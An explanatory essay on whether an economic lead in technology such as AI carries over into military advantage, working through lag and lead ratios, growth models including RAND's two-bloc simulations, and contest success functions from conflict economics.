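# Does an economic lead in technology carry over to military contests?

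## The question and the terms it needs

A country holds a technological lead when it can use a technology that its rivals cannot yet use. Such leads have often changed what countries can do to one another, even when nobody intended the technology as a weapon. The marine chronometer, a clock accurate enough for ships to find their longitude, came out of commercial navigation, and it let European navies reach countries that had been safe from them. In *AI and International Security*, a paper from the AI company OpenAI, Pruet, Makanju and colleagues (2026) use this case among others to argue that general-purpose technologies (those with many uses across an economy, such as electricity or computing) and long-run economic shifts have often changed the balance of power more than particular weapons have.

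A first-mover advantage is what an actor gains by developing or adopting a technology before its rivals. A head start normally makes the leading country richer, but it may not make that country more likely to win a war, or to get its way when war is the alternative. Economic gains add up, so a country that was richer for ten years has had the benefit of those years even if everyone else then catches up. The outcome of a war depends on how the two sides compare when they fight, and a bargain struck under threat of war depends on how they expect to compare. A large economic first-mover advantage can therefore bring almost no military advantage.

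### A three-year lead

Suppose two countries each produce 100 a year. One adopts a technology that raises its yearly output to 110, and the other adopts it three years later. The leader gains 10 a year for three years, so its cumulative gain, the total over its lead, is 30. When the follower catches up, that total stops growing but does not shrink.

Now suppose the two fight, and assume for the moment that military strength follows current output. In year one the leader has 110 against 100. In year five both have 110, so the early start gives the leader no military advantage, although its citizens lived better for three years.

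The exception is a leader that stored its gain as weapons. Suppose each country starts with weapons worth 50, spends 5 percent of its output on more of them every year, and owns weapons that never wear out. If the leader keeps spending 5 percent, after three years it has 66.5 against 65, a lead of about 2 percent, because most of both arsenals dates from before the new technology. If it has the same economic lead but adds the whole windfall of 10 a year to its old budget of 5, it has 95 against 65 after three years and is still ahead by 106 to 76 in year five.

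The leader could instead put the 30 into factories or research. Factories that return 10 percent a year would raise its output to 113, against the follower's 110, and this small lead would last as long as the factories do. Research may bring the next technology early, so that a second lead begins about when the first one ends. If this kept happening, the follower would face a series of short leads that looked much like a permanent one.

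The date of the contest matters a good deal. The leader should force it in year one, and the follower should stall. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage*, an essay on whether advanced AI could let one actor dominate the world, describes a similar situation in the late 1940s. Only the United States had practical atomic weapons and the means to deliver them, and both governments knew that Soviet ones were on the way. Several American hawks, including senior officers, argued for a preventive war. The idea went no further than a strategy exercise, and the opportunity shrank as the Soviet Union built bombers and then missiles.

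A short lead can also have lasting results if the rivals settle something irreversible during it. ChinaTalk's *AI Race* calls such contests definite races and gives the colonisation of the Moon as an example. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) similarly argues that a country ahead for a while could claim most of the energy in space, and would still hold it after others had matched its technology. Writers at Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argue that competition in AI has no finish line, and that racing ahead often speeds up competitors because the knowledge leaks. By contrast, an article from the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, holds that the first country to build artificial general intelligence (AGI, a system able to do any task that people can do) would keep its monopoly almost indefinitely, with fatal results for the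 loser. In the earlier example, Lawfare's writers would expect the rivals to be close to level in year five, while the Lowy article implies that the contest would already be over.

### Lag and lead ratio

The lag is the time by which the follower trails the leader. The lead ratio is the leader's current level divided by the follower's. In the example, the lag is three years, and the lead ratio is 1.1 until the follower adopts the technology and 1 afterwards.

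That example has a single jump in it. Where technology keeps improving, a follower can stay three years behind for decades, and what the three years amount to depends on how fast both sides are growing. If output doubles every T years, a lag of L years gives

lead ratio = 2^(L/T)

Forethought puts the recent doubling time of national output at roughly 30 years. At that pace, a three-year lag means a lead ratio of 1.07. The ratio rises to 1.23 if output doubles every ten years, and to 8 if it doubles every year, which Forethought considers possible at some point after AGI. A ratio of 8 is about that between the American and British economies today. Coefficient Giving, a philanthropic funder, compares this to the Tour de France, where a fixed gap in time becomes a growing gap in distance when the riders reach a downhill stretch, even if nobody pedals harder.

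If the leader and the follower grow at the same steady rate, the ratio of their outputs stays constant, but the absolute gap widens every year. Models of conflict differ on whether that widening gap matters in a war.

### Absolute and relative payoffs

A payoff is absolute if it depends only on what an actor has, and relative if it depends on how that compares with what a rival has. If a technology lifts two rival countries from 100 to 110, each gains 10 in absolute terms but nothing in relative terms.

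The same decision can raise one measure and lower the other. Suppose the leader's output is 110 and the follower's is 100, and a trade deal would add 5 to the leader's output and 8 to the follower's. The leader's output would rise to 115, but its lead ratio would fall from 1.10 to 1.06. Forethought describes the same choice on a larger scale. A government that wanted its country to outgrow the rest of the world would have to block foreign sales of new technology. This would lower the country's own output but raise its share of future world output, because it would slow diffusion, the spread of a technology from the leader to others through trade, copying, espionage or independent work.

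Scholars of international relations argued for years about which of the two payoffs states pursue. Neoliberal institutionalists assumed that states care mainly about absolute gains and expected considerable cooperation, while structural realists assumed that states care mainly about relative gains and expected conflict. Powell (1991), in *Absolute and Relative Gains in International Relations Theory*, shifted the focus from what states want to the constraints they face. The blog post *'Absolute Gains or Relative Gains' Kind of Misses the Point* (2024) explains the idea with firms. Economists assume that a monopolist and a firm in a crowded market both maximise profit, and they attribute the difference in behaviour to the market. Similarly, a state may want only its own security and prosperity and still watch its rival's gains closely wherever the rival could use them against it.

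The post also discusses a stronger argument from the political scientist R. Harrison Wagner, that two sides must divide anything important enough to fight over, so whatever one side gets, the other does not. When China and India reaffirmed the status quo on their disputed border in 1993, India accepted less than it wanted and China kept what it held. Goodwill that followed was an added benefit of the agreement and did not change the division. The argument seems right about territory, but it does not apply to output, because two countries can both become 10 percent richer. However, output pays for the armies that decide who gets the territory, so a gain that was absolute when a country earned it becomes relative once the country spends it on arms.

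The importance of relative gains also depends on the number of rivals. Duncan Snidal's *Relative Gains and the Pattern of International Cooperation* (1991) shows that they hinder cooperation between two states but matter much less among several, because a state that turns down a profitable deal to hold back one rival falls behind all the others. Bennett School's *The AI Arms Race and economic security* (2026) makes a related criticism of current policy, that the arms-race metaphor presents AI as a zero-sum contest between the United States and China, when for most countries it is a general-purpose technology that could raise growth. This is a fair objection to treating every use of AI as a military matter, but it doesn't address how the United States and China would fare in a war.

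### Two meanings of "only the maximum matters"

People often say that in war, unlike in business, only the maximum matters. The phrase covers two largely unrelated claims.

One claim is that the stronger side takes everything, however small its margin. The other is that a side's strength depends only on its best capability, meaning the highest level of performance it can use. Someone can accept either claim and reject the other.

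Economists who study contests between groups treat these as two separate assumptions. Barbieri, Malueg and Topolyan (2013), in *The Best-Shot All-Pay (Group) Auction with Complete Information*, assume both that a group's performance equals the highest effort of any member and that the group with the highest performance wins for certain. Chowdhury, Lee and Sheremeta (2013), in *Top guns may not fire*, keep the first assumption, but in the main case they solve, a group's chance of winning is its best effort divided by the sum of all the groups' best efforts. They suggest NATO and the Warsaw Pact as possible examples of alliances whose performance equals that of their best member. Some economists still combine the two assumptions, for instance Boosey, Brookins and Ryvkin (2025) in *Entry and disclosure in group contests*.

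The choice matters a lot. For example, Side A has one excellent capability, rated 11, and two poor ones, each rated 1. Side B has three good ones, each rated 10.

| What counts inside a side | How strength turns into victory | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Only the best capability (11 against 10) | The higher side wins for certain | A wins |
| Only the best capability (11 against 10) | Odds in proportion to strength | A wins 52 percent of the time |
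| The sum of capabilities (13 against 30) | The higher side wins for certain | B wins |
| The sum of capabilities (13 against 30) | Odds in proportion to strength | A wins 30 percent of the time |

A country that has the most advanced technology but little of it is in the position of side A. The conclusion that it will certainly win requires both claims, and the fact that wars tend to have a winner supports at most the first. Whether the second holds depends on the task. One working method is enough to break an enemy's cipher, but holding a long front takes many ordinary units.

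### From technology to outcome

Several steps separate a technological lead from a won war. The technology has to raise output, the government has to turn some of that output into arms, the armed forces have to turn the arms into units that can fight, and those units have to win. A lead can shrink or grow at each step.

*Measuring National Power in the Postindustrial Age*, a 2000 study from the American research organisation RAND, describes a similar chain. Innovations cluster in a "leading sector", the country where they begin accumulates capital faster than others, and it uses the proceeds to build effective military forces. According to the study, diffusion, imitation, competing innovations and diminishing returns always end a country's dominance of a leading sector, but until then the dominance has usually been large enough to pay for military supremacy. The study's examples run from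 Genoa and Venice through Portugal, the Dutch Republic and Britain to the United States. The list includes only countries that became dominant, which weakens it as evidence because it cannot show how often a leading economy failed to turn its lead into power.

The steps can also come in a different order. According to RAND's study, a new technology may have immediate military uses without first making the country rich, and a military innovation may come before the wealth.

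An economic lead can disappear at these links, even with the small numbers of the three-year example. A follower with an output of 100 matches the leader's arms budget by spending 5.5 percent where the leader spends 5 percent of 110. If equipment takes four years to get from the budget to the troops, the two armies are still equal in year one, and the leader's larger purchases begin to arrive only in year five, after its economic lead has ended. Richard Danzig, a former US Secretary of the Navy whom Pruet and colleagues interviewed, thinks that AI's effect on the military depends less on the technology than on how well the forces assimilate it. On the last link, an overview of power in Asia from the National Bureau of Asian Research (NBR) treats military capability as a necessary part of national power but, on its own, a poor predictor of how regional disputes turn out.

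The most extreme kind of lead is what the philosopher Nick Bostrom, in *Superintelligence* (2014), called a decisive strategic advantage, meaning a lead in technology and other respects large enough for its holder to achieve "complete world domination". This requires much more than winning a war. The EA Forum's *Decisive strategic advantage* adds that the standard changes over time, since a technology that would have conquered the world of the year 1000 might not be enough now, and that dominating the world may be considerably harder than threatening to destroy it. Bostrom separated having such an advantage from being willing to use it. *Evaluating Decisive Strategic Advantage* includes willingness in the definition, on the grounds that a weapon its owner would never use can hardly be decisive. The essay also collects objections to different steps between a technological lead and world domination: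 rivals may learn the leader's secrets, new weapons may take long to build and to fit into existing forces, and a victim may still be able to fire a few nuclear missiles in return.

*Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report (Sytsma, 2026), uses its title as the name for an economic counterpart, an economic lead that reinforces itself so that the follower cannot restore the balance. Sytsma calls it an open question whether such a lead would bring military dominance, and a short essay with the same title says that the model "traces income gaps, not military or geopolitical power". Forethought also sets aside whether other countries would use force to stop one of them from pulling ahead. Both works cover the link from technology to output, but not the other three links.

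## How growth models turn an early lead into an economic gap

The simplest growth model of a technological lead assumes that the follower stays L years behind on the leader's path and that output doubles every T years. The leader's output is then 2^(L/T) times the follower's, which is the lead-ratio formula. *Agreements Have a Clock* (2026), a paper on agreements to restrain AI, starts its follower six months behind. The size of the gap that lag produces depends on the growth rate. At 3 percent annual growth, output takes about 23 years to double and the ratio is 1.015. If output doubled every year, the ratio would be 1.41, and if it doubled every month, the ratio would be 64.

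The ratio is 64 only if the follower still needs six months to copy the leader when the whole economy doubles every month. If copying speeds up as much as everything else, the lag L shrinks in proportion to the doubling time T, and the ratio doesn't change. With monthly doubling, a 16-hour lag would again give a ratio of 1.015. Much of the disagreement about AI and economic dominance is about whether L would stay fixed as T falls.

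### Catch-up growth

Economists who model diffusion often expect the lag to shrink, at least between countries that trade. Lucas (2009), in *Trade and the Diffusion of the Industrial Revolution*, fitted a model of open economies to data from the 19th and 20th centuries, and it predicts that income levels and growth rates converge. Tonetti, in *Trade and Diffusion*, writes the mechanism in one line:

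follower's growth rate = μ(H/h)^θ

H and h are the leader's and the follower's output per person, μ is the leader's growth rate, and θ is the strength of the spillover from leader to follower. Suppose μ is 2 percent a year and θ is 0.5. A follower with a quarter of the leader's output per person then grows at 4 percent, and one with half of it grows at 2.8 percent. The ratio H/h always falls, but more and more slowly, and takes about 53 years to go from 4 to 2.

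Diffusion has been slow in practice too. Comin and Hobijn (2010) studied 15 technologies in 166 countries and found that countries adopted them an average of 45 years after invention, with shorter delays for newer technologies. *How do new technologies diffuse*, a working paper from the World Intellectual Property Organization, covers 31 technologies, including recent digital and energy ones, and reports an average delay of 41 years.

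A follower can also adopt a technology almost as early as the leader and still fall further behind economically, because it makes little use of it. *If Technology Has Arrived Everywhere* (2022) separates the date of adoption from the intensity of use, and estimates that non-Western countries used technologies about half as intensively as Western ones. According to the abstract, quoted in Marginal Revolution's *If technology has arrived everywhere, why has income diverged?* (2018), poor countries' adoption lags moved closer to those of rich countries while their intensity of use fell further behind, and the widening gap in use accounts for the divergence of incomes in the 20th century.

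The Industrial Revolution began the Great Divergence, in which industrialising countries pulled away from the rest. The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* considers whether AI could bring a second one. The historical averages are a poor guide to this question because they mostly compare rich countries with much poorer ones. A rival with its own laboratories and chip designers should copy faster than the average of 139 countries. Even so, it may not catch up completely. *Leaders and Followers* presents a model in which knowledge moves easily within a country but slowly across borders, and some countries can keep their lead over others.

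### Growth that keeps speeding up

With a fixed lag, the lead ratio rises only if growth itself accelerates. Tom Davidson, who wrote Forethought's essay on whether one country could outgrow the rest of the world, illustrates this with the equation

Y(t) = Y0 / (1 − kY0t)

where Y0 is a country's starting output and k sets the pace. In this equation an economy's growth rate is k times its output, so bigger economies grow faster. Suppose the leader starts at 1.2, the follower starts at 1, and k is 0.01.

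| Year | Leader | Follower | Lead ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.2 | 1 | 1.2 |
| 50 | 3 | 2 | 1.5 |
| 80 | 30 | 5 | 6 |
| 83 | 300 | 5.9 | 51 |

The leader's output becomes infinite a few months after year 83, so the equation must stop being realistic some time before then. The follower moves along the same curve, always exactly 16.7 years behind, but the ratio between their outputs rises because the leader's output grows by a larger factor over each 16.7-year period. Davidson estimates that output would have to double every couple of years for one country to end up with the vast majority of world output. At that pace, a lag of 16.7 years is more than eight doublings, so the leader's output would be over 300 times the follower's.

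Output has not grown like this in recent history, but there is reason to expect it after AGI because economies could then manufacture labour. At present, extra output buys machines but not many extra workers. If AI and robots could do all the work, output could be used to build more of them, and they would produce more output. Trammell and Korinek reviewed economic models of this process and found that full automation of production would raise growth dramatically, even if people still did the research. Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026) added research to this feedback loop in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?* In one of their simulations, AI does all software research and only 5 percent of the work in other sectors, and output goes to infinity within six years.

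Jones and Tonetti (2026), in *Past Automation and Future A.I*, get much slower growth by treating tasks as "weak links". Production needs every task, so one scarce task limits output even when everything else is unlimited. They estimated past automation in the United States and ran the model forward. If AI continues the historical pattern, growth reaches only 2.5 percent a year by 2075, and at that rate a leader six months ahead has 1.012 times the follower's output. If the whole economy automates as fast as the computer industry has, output becomes infinite in the model, but not until about 2060.

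Jones (2026), in *A.I. and Our Economic Future*, concludes that the large gains will come only once machines have taken over the vast majority of weak links. Davidson and colleagues accept that bottlenecks matter, but find that they don't prevent explosive growth if automation spreads across tasks quickly enough. Both could therefore agree on the condition for explosive growth, and they differ mainly on how soon it will be met. Research may also have its own bottleneck. Epoch AI's *Parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity* points out that in standard models, doubling the number of researchers speeds up progress by the same proportion however many there already are, which is implausible when AI supplies millions of them. The essay still concludes that an explosion is likely, though on weaker evidence.

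### Could one country outgrow the rest?

If growth does accelerate along the curve above, the largest economy grows fastest and eventually produces nearly everything. Davidson starts from this outcome and considers what could stop it.

Trade is one obstacle to widening an early lead, because countries that trade extensively grow as a single economy. The United States, with about 25 percent of world output, would fall behind a bloc containing everyone else. To pull ahead, a country needs more than half of world output, either alone or with allies. Davidson thinks a lead in AI could raise the American share above half. Britain's share of world output rose eightfold during its industrial rise, and if American output grew eightfold relative to everyone else's, the American share would be about 70 percent. This is a weak precedent, because Britain's share went from roughly 1 percent to roughly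 8 percent and never came near half. Forming a bloc looks easier, since the United States and its allies already produce more than half of world output.

But no country makes everything it needs. A country that stopped trading would have to rediscover, for example, what the Dutch firm ASML knows about the machines that print advanced chips. Davidson replies that even if ending trade cut every country's output by two-thirds, a leader that had produced more than half of total output would still produce more than half. If its output doubled every year, it would also recover the loss in about 19 months. The leader could instead reduce its trade gradually, or threaten to stop trading in order to negotiate terms that kept it ahead.

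The reply depends on both sides losing the same fraction of their output. Suppose a leader with 60 percent of world output cuts itself off from trade and its output falls to a third, while the other countries, which still trade with one another, keep two thirds of theirs. The leader's share drops to 43 percent, and the others can then outgrow it.

Davidson finds diffusion the most convincing objection. Japan and China grew faster than the United States for decades by adopting technology that already existed. In AI, the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1 built on American training techniques, and OpenAI made its reasoning model o1 easier to reproduce just by announcing it with a graph of how its performance improved with more computing. Competitors can also buy access to a model and train another on its answers, or buy a robot and take it apart to see how it works.

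Normal commerce would spread the technology further. Most of the world's factories and workers are outside the United States, so American AI companies would earn the most by selling their systems abroad. German manufacturers, for example, would use them to build the new robots in Germany, and those robots would build the next generation there too. A leader that wanted to outgrow the rest of the world would have to block such sales, which would take a large, coordinated effort. Davidson thinks this effort might come from a small group that had seized power, or from an American-led bloc that extended today's controls on chip exports to leave authoritarian countries behind.

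The diffusion objection is much weaker if the follower has no comparable AI. If the leader's research runs a hundred times faster than human research, and human engineers need a year to take apart a new machine and learn to build it, the leader makes a century's worth of progress at the old pace in that year, and the copy is useless. If the follower has AI nearly as good as the leader's, copying should speed up about as much as inventing does, perhaps more, since the copier starts with a working example. The two cases differ in whether L stays fixed when T falls, and nobody has data on that.

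A bloc that outgrew the rest would also set a precedent for its own breakup. If 51 of 100 equal partners can leave 49 behind, then 26 of the 51 can later leave the other 25 behind. Davidson thinks that a shared ideology could hold a bloc together and that a government could stop part of its country from breaking away.

Davidson separately argues that a country could claim most of the energy in space while it was ahead, even without accelerating growth. Less than a billionth of the sun's energy reaches the Earth, so whoever controls the rest of the solar system controls nearly all the usable energy. If countries claimed it in proportion to their output, a country with 60 percent of world output would get 60 percent of the energy, which would make its lead permanent but no larger. To increase its share, the leader would have to gain more than a proportional amount by arriving first. Davidson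 finds this plausible but leaves the question open.

### RAND's two-bloc model

Sytsma's model of a decisive economic advantage directly describes the gaps between a leading and a following bloc, rather than putting both on a shared path, so a lead either fades or reinforces itself. Each gap is the natural logarithm of a ratio, so doubling the gap squares the ratio. A gap of zero means parity, 0.69 means a twofold lead and 4.6 means a hundredfold lead.

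The income gap y comes from gaps in capital per person (k), technology quality (x) and deployment (z), which is how much AI labour a bloc has at work:

y = αk + (1 − α)(x + z)

Sytsma sets α, capital's share of income, at 0.3. If x and z add up to 0.10 and investment hasn't yet responded, the income gap is 0.07. If investment responds quickly, k and the income gap both rise to 0.10. The equation treats AI as a perfect substitute for human labour, so a shortage of people never limits output.

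Three more equations give the yearly rates of change of the gaps in technology, deployment and hardware (h). Here, a, b and c replace three versions of λ in the original.

x′ = φ + ax + β × (the smaller of z and h)

z′ = ξ + ρx + bz − τ × (z − h, when positive)

h′ = ψ + μy + ch

The terms φ, ξ and ψ represent the head start, which widens the gaps for a few months or years and then fades. After that, the technology gap depends on a and β. If a is negative, the follower learns from the leader and the gap closes; a value of −0.14 would halve it in about five years. If a is positive, better AI helps the leader build even better AI, and the gap widens by itself. β measures how much a bloc learns from using AI on a large scale, which requires enough hardware to run it.

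In the deployment equation, the term ρx is included because better systems are easier to put to work. The term bz is always negative, because markets fill up and followers imitate. When deployment runs ahead of hardware, τ pulls it back. In the hardware equation, μ measures how strongly higher income increases the supply of chips, data centres and power, and c is negative because followers build these things too.

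Consider what happens after the head start, if hardware is plentiful and capital adjusts quickly. Only x and z then matter. Suppose a and b are both negative, so that each gap would close if nothing fed it. A technology gap of x sustains a deployment gap of ρx/|b|, the size at which new deployment just offsets the decay. That deployment adds βρx/|b| a year to the technology gap, while diffusion removes |a|x. The gap widens if the addition is larger, which means that

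βρ > ab

For example, let a and b both be −0.2, so that ab is 0.04. If β and ρ are both 0.1, their product is 0.01 and the lead dies out. If both are 0.3, the product is 0.09 and the gaps end up doubling about every seven years. Because the gaps are measured in logarithms, a twofold lead becomes fourfold after seven years and sixteenfold after fourteen. Sytsma calls this loop a development flywheel, and it can widen the gap even though technology constantly leaks to the follower. If a is positive, ab is negative, so the inequality always holds and any head start grows, however small.

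A shortage of hardware might seem to help the follower, because it limits how much AI the leader can deploy. In the model it can instead protect the leader. The leader's higher income buys more hardware, which lets it deploy more AI and learn more from it, and the better technology raises its income again. With fast capital adjustment, this reinvestment loop widens the gap if

βμ > a(c + μ)

When a and c are both −0.2 and the leader puts a share μ = 0.05 of its extra income into hardware, the loop widens its lead if β, which measures how much it learns from deployment, is above 0.6. If μ is 0.1, β only has to be above 0.2. A leader that puts twice as much of its extra income into hardware can therefore pull away while learning a third as much from deployment.

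### What the simulations found

Most of these parameters are unknown, so Sytsma drew them at random from wide ranges and ran 4,000 simulations of 20 years each. Capital adjusted either quickly or slowly, and the head start lasted 3, 6, 12 or 24 months. The head start here is the period during which outside advantages widen the gaps, not a lag as defined in the first formula. At the top of the range, 24 months is enough to produce a sevenfold lead in technology alone.

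Between 20 and 24 percent of the runs converged, depending on the head start and the speed of capital. Between 39 and 62 percent ended with a hundredfold income gap, which requires the leader to grow about 26 percentage points a year faster than the follower for two decades. The rest diverged slowly, with an average income ratio of only 1.3 after 20 years. These runs also meet the model's definition of "decisive", though the word seems strong for a lead of that size.

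A longer head start made the gaps bigger but did not make divergence much more common. With fast capital, the share of hundredfold gaps rose from 46 percent after a 3-month head start to 62 percent after a 24-month one, while the share of runs that converged stayed near 20 percent. The head start had little effect on whether runs converged because the inequalities above contain no term for the size or length of the initial lead.

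Technology reinforced itself (a was positive) in 1,942 of the 2,024 runs that reached a hundredfold gap, or 96 percent. These runs took about ten years on average to reach that gap. The reinvestment loop produced another 80 cases, and the flywheel alone produced 2. Most leads that began with the flywheel soon ran into hardware limits, and reinvestment then drove their growth.

These percentages should not be read as probabilities, because they depend heavily on the range Sytsma chose for the parameter a. Sytsma drew a evenly from −0.30 to 0.50, so about five draws in eight were positive. A positive value makes technology self-reinforcing and widens the gap, which explains most of the 80 percent of runs that diverged. Estimating from the published counts, about 78 percent of the runs with a positive value reached a hundredfold gap, compared with 5 or 6 percent of the others. If the chance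 of a positive value were one in ten and everything else stayed the same, about 13 percent of runs would reach a hundredfold gap.

The upper limit of 0.50 is largely a guess. Sytsma starts from an estimate that AI software progress doubles effective computing power every six months, and supposes that automated research would make that progress four times as fast. He then assumes that half of software progress matters for the technology gap and that a quarter of the speed-up stays with the leader after diffusion. The result is 0.53, which he rounds down. If a tenth stayed with the leader, the same calculation would give about 0.2.

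Forethought's *Once AI research is automated, will AI progress accelerate?* offers some indirect evidence on the sign of *a*. It gives odds of about 50 percent that better software alone could keep AI progress accelerating, 65 percent for better chip technology alone and 80 percent for greater chip production alone. These odds don't apply directly to the model, because progress could accelerate in the leading country and leak to other countries just as fast, in which case *a* would not be positive.

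### When the follower intervenes

Sytsma also reran the simulations that had reached a hundredfold gap and let the follower respond with one of two policies once the leader was five times richer. "Full-stack denial" slows the leader's research and restricts its hardware and reinvestment. "Ecosystem containment" keeps the leader's AI out of other countries' markets, so the leader earns and learns less from deploying it. The table shows the share of runs in which each policy prevented a hundredfold gap by year 20.

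| Policy | Strength | Self-reinforcing technology | Other runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full-stack denial | Weak | 3.0% | 30.1% |
| | Medium | 6.2% | 67.5% |
| | Strong | 11.5% | 92.8% |
| Ecosystem containment | Weak | 0.3% | 9.6% |
| | Medium | 0.6% | 14.5% |
| | Strong | 0.8% | 19.3% |

When strong denial failed to prevent the gap, it still delayed the gap by little more than a year in runs where technology reinforced itself, and by about seven years in the others. Acting early helped a good deal. Strong denial that began while the lead was still small prevented the gap in about a quarter of the self-reinforcing runs. Sytsma concludes that when a follower acts may matter more than how forcefully it acts.

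The contrast between the columns comes partly from the simulations' assumptions. Even strong denial lowers a by only 0.06, so a leader whose a is 0.30 drops to 0.24 and keeps pulling away. A policy that could stop the leader's research altogether would do much better, but the simulations don't include one. The last column is based on only about 80 runs. A follower with a fifth of the leader's income may have trouble restricting the leader's hardware at all, unless it or a friendly country makes something the leader can't replace.

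### What these models leave out

Sytsma's equations are linear and their parameters are fixed, so once a gap starts to widen, it keeps widening indefinitely. In Tonetti's formula, by contrast, the pull on the follower strengthens faster as the gap grows. With θ at 0.5, a follower facing a hundredfold gap would grow ten times as fast as the leader. Sytsma acknowledges in a footnote that a stronger pull at larger gaps could turn endless divergence into a very large but finite lead. The simulated hundredfold gaps are therefore more doubtful than the finding that feedback can outpace diffusion.

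The model assumes that both blocs produce a single good and don't trade with each other. In reality, trade could help the follower grow, or could make it depend on the leader. The model also leaves out the possibility that the follower finds allies or that someone loses control of an AI system. Sytsma considers one major assumption in more detail, that AI can replace people in every task. Relaxing it changes the timing and size of the gap but doesn't rule out a decisive economic advantage. While people still do much of the work, extra AI adds less to output, and the feedback through deployment is weaker.

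For a military contest, the larger omission is that the model represents output as one number. A hundredfold lead in income could consist of software, medicine and entertainment, or of missiles, and the equations would be the same. The RAND model also tracks only the gaps, so it doesn't show how strong the follower is in absolute terms. A follower could finish a run a hundred times poorer than the leader and still be richer, and better armed, than it is today. Sytsma states that a decisive economic advantage "is not a claim about coercive dominance", which would also depend on institutions, deterrence and government choices.

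## How contest models turn resources into odds of winning

Sytsma's equations only go as far as an income gap. Economists link resources to a military outcome with a contest function, a formula that turns two sides' efforts into each side's probability of winning. Effort can mean soldiers, ships or money spent on arms. We assume for now that the leader's effort is 120 and the follower's is 100.

The same formulas can also describe shares of a prize. A result of 55 percent may mean that the leader has a 55 percent chance of taking a whole province, or that it gets 55 percent of the province.

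### Three contest functions

The most widely used contest function is the ratio form, which the economist Gordon Tullock applied to lobbying in 1980:

p1 = C1^m / (C1^m + C2^m)

Here p1 is the leader's probability of winning, C1 and C2 are the leader's and the follower's efforts, and the exponent m is the decisiveness of the contest. At m = 0, effort makes no difference. At m = 1, each side's chance is proportional to its effort, so a leader with an effort of 120 against the follower's 100 wins with probability 120/220, or 54.5 percent. With the same efforts, that probability is 63 percent at m = 3 and 86 percent at m = 10.

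As m grows towards infinity, the ratio form approaches the all-pay rule, named after auctions in which losers also pay their bids. Under this rule, the side with the higher effort always wins, and equal efforts give even chances. An effort of 101 against 100 is therefore as certain to win as 1,000 against 100. Lanchester's laws, which are equations for attrition in battle, give the same all-or-nothing result.

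The difference form depends on how many units of effort separate the two sides:

p1 = 1 / (1 + exp(k(C2 − C1)))

Here exp(x) is e, about 2.718, raised to the power x, and k sets how much each unit of difference changes the odds. With k = 0.04, a lead of 20 units gives the leader a 69 percent chance of winning.

### When both sides grow

Suppose both countries double their output and keep spending the same share of it on arms. Their efforts rise from 120 and 100 to 240 and 200. The ratio is still 1.2, but the gap grows from 20 to 40. The table gives the leader's chance of winning before and after the doubling, and also if each side had instead added 100.

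| Contest function | 120 against 100 | Both double (240 against 200) | Both add 100 (220 against 200) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ratio, m = 1 | 54.5% | 54.5% | 52% |
| Ratio, m = 3 | 63% | 63% | 57% |
| Ratio, m = 10 | 86% | 86% | 72% |
| Difference, k = 0.04 | 69% | 83% | 69% |
| All-pay | 100% | 100% | 100% |

In the ratio form, doubling both sides' efforts does not change the odds. In the difference form, it raises the leader's chance of winning from 69 to 83 percent, although its relative lead is the same. A follower that stays three years behind on the same steady growth path would therefore keep the same chance of winning if the ratio form describes war, but would have a lower chance each year if the difference form does.

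That gloomier result assumes that k stays the same for decades. One more warship may well count for less between large fleets than between small ones. If k halves whenever both efforts double, the difference form gives 69 percent before and after the doubling, so growth doesn't change the odds in that form either.

The result is also specific to this formula. *An axiomatization of difference-form contest success functions* (Cubel and Sanchez-Pages, 2016) describes a family of difference-based functions that can be scale invariant, so that doubling both efforts leaves the odds unchanged. This is possible because doubling both efforts keeps the gap at the same fraction of the total. For example, a gap of 20 in a total of 220 becomes a gap of 40 in a total of 440.

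### Where each form fits

Hirshleifer (1989) makes the case for the difference form in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*. He expected it to suit wars in which the loser has places to hide, information is poor, and the winner gets tired or distracted. The ratio form, he expected, would suit fights under nearly ideal conditions, with a uniform battlefield, full information and weapons that never lose effectiveness.

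In the ratio form, a side that makes no effort loses everything to an opponent that commits a single soldier. In the difference form with k = 0.04, a side that makes no effort against an effort of 50 still keeps 12 percent. This was one of Hirshleifer's reasons for preferring the difference form. He found it more realistic because a conqueror has to find the spoils and carry them off, which takes effort even when nobody resists. A country that surrenders can therefore expect to keep part of what it had.

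He also thought that the big gain in battle comes from moving from slightly weaker than the enemy to slightly stronger. In the difference form, the chance of winning rises fastest when the two sides' efforts are equal. Against an effort of 100, raising one's own from 95 to 105 raises the chance of winning from 45 to 55 percent. In the ratio form, the chance always rises fastest somewhere below equality. At m = 3 this happens at an effort of 79, where the chance of winning is only one in three, and at m = 1 or less the first unit of effort adds the most. But at m = 10 it happens at 98, so this objection to the ratio form is weak if war is highly decisive.

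Hirshleifer cites some evidence from Trevor Dupuy, a retired American colonel who compiled data on battles. Dupuy's curves for Allied and German forces in the Second World War were steepest slightly away from equal numbers, which he attributed to German units performing better.

### Peace and submission

The two forms also differ in whether a side would ever choose not to fight. Hirshleifer showed this by letting each side pick its effort, taking the other's as given. A side that values the prize at V receives V times its probability of winning, minus its effort. This leaves out much of what goes into real decisions about how much to arm, but it is enough to show the difference.

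Suppose neither side arms and they split the prize equally. In the ratio form this can't last, because a side that adds one soldier goes from half the prize to all of it. In the difference form, the first unit of effort raises its owner's chance by only k/4, which is worth kV/4 and costs 1. Peace is therefore stable if

V ≤ 4/k

With k = 0.04, the limit is 100. When the prize is worth that much, each side gets 50 if both stay unarmed. If one side armed with an effort of 10 and the other didn't, it would win just under 60 percent of the time and end up with 49.9 on average, slightly less than it gets by staying unarmed.

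One side may also arm while the other submits. In Hirshleifer's example, k is again 0.04, and the stronger side values the prize at 400 and the weaker side at 100. The stronger side makes an effort of 65.8, the weaker side makes none, and the stronger side gets 93.3 percent of the prize, for a net gain of 307.4. The weaker side gets the other 6.7 percent, which is worth 6.7 to it. If it matched the stronger side's effort, it would win half the time, which is worth 50 to it, less than the 65.8 of effort required.

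The example is fairly easy because a side that values the prize at 100 has no reason to fight anybody. With k = 0.04, an extra unit of effort never adds more than one percentage point to its odds of winning, so it gains at most 1, which only offsets the effort. If it valued the prize at 150, it would do better to resist. An effort of 99 against 65.8 would win 79 percent of the time and leave it with about 20, compared with 10 from submitting. The stronger side would then want to change its own effort, and so on. Hirshleifer found that when the two valuations are this close, at least one side has to choose its effort at random.

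In the ratio form, neither side ever submits completely. If the weaker side did not arm, the stronger side would cut its own effort to almost nothing, and the weaker side could then take a good part of the prize by arming a little.

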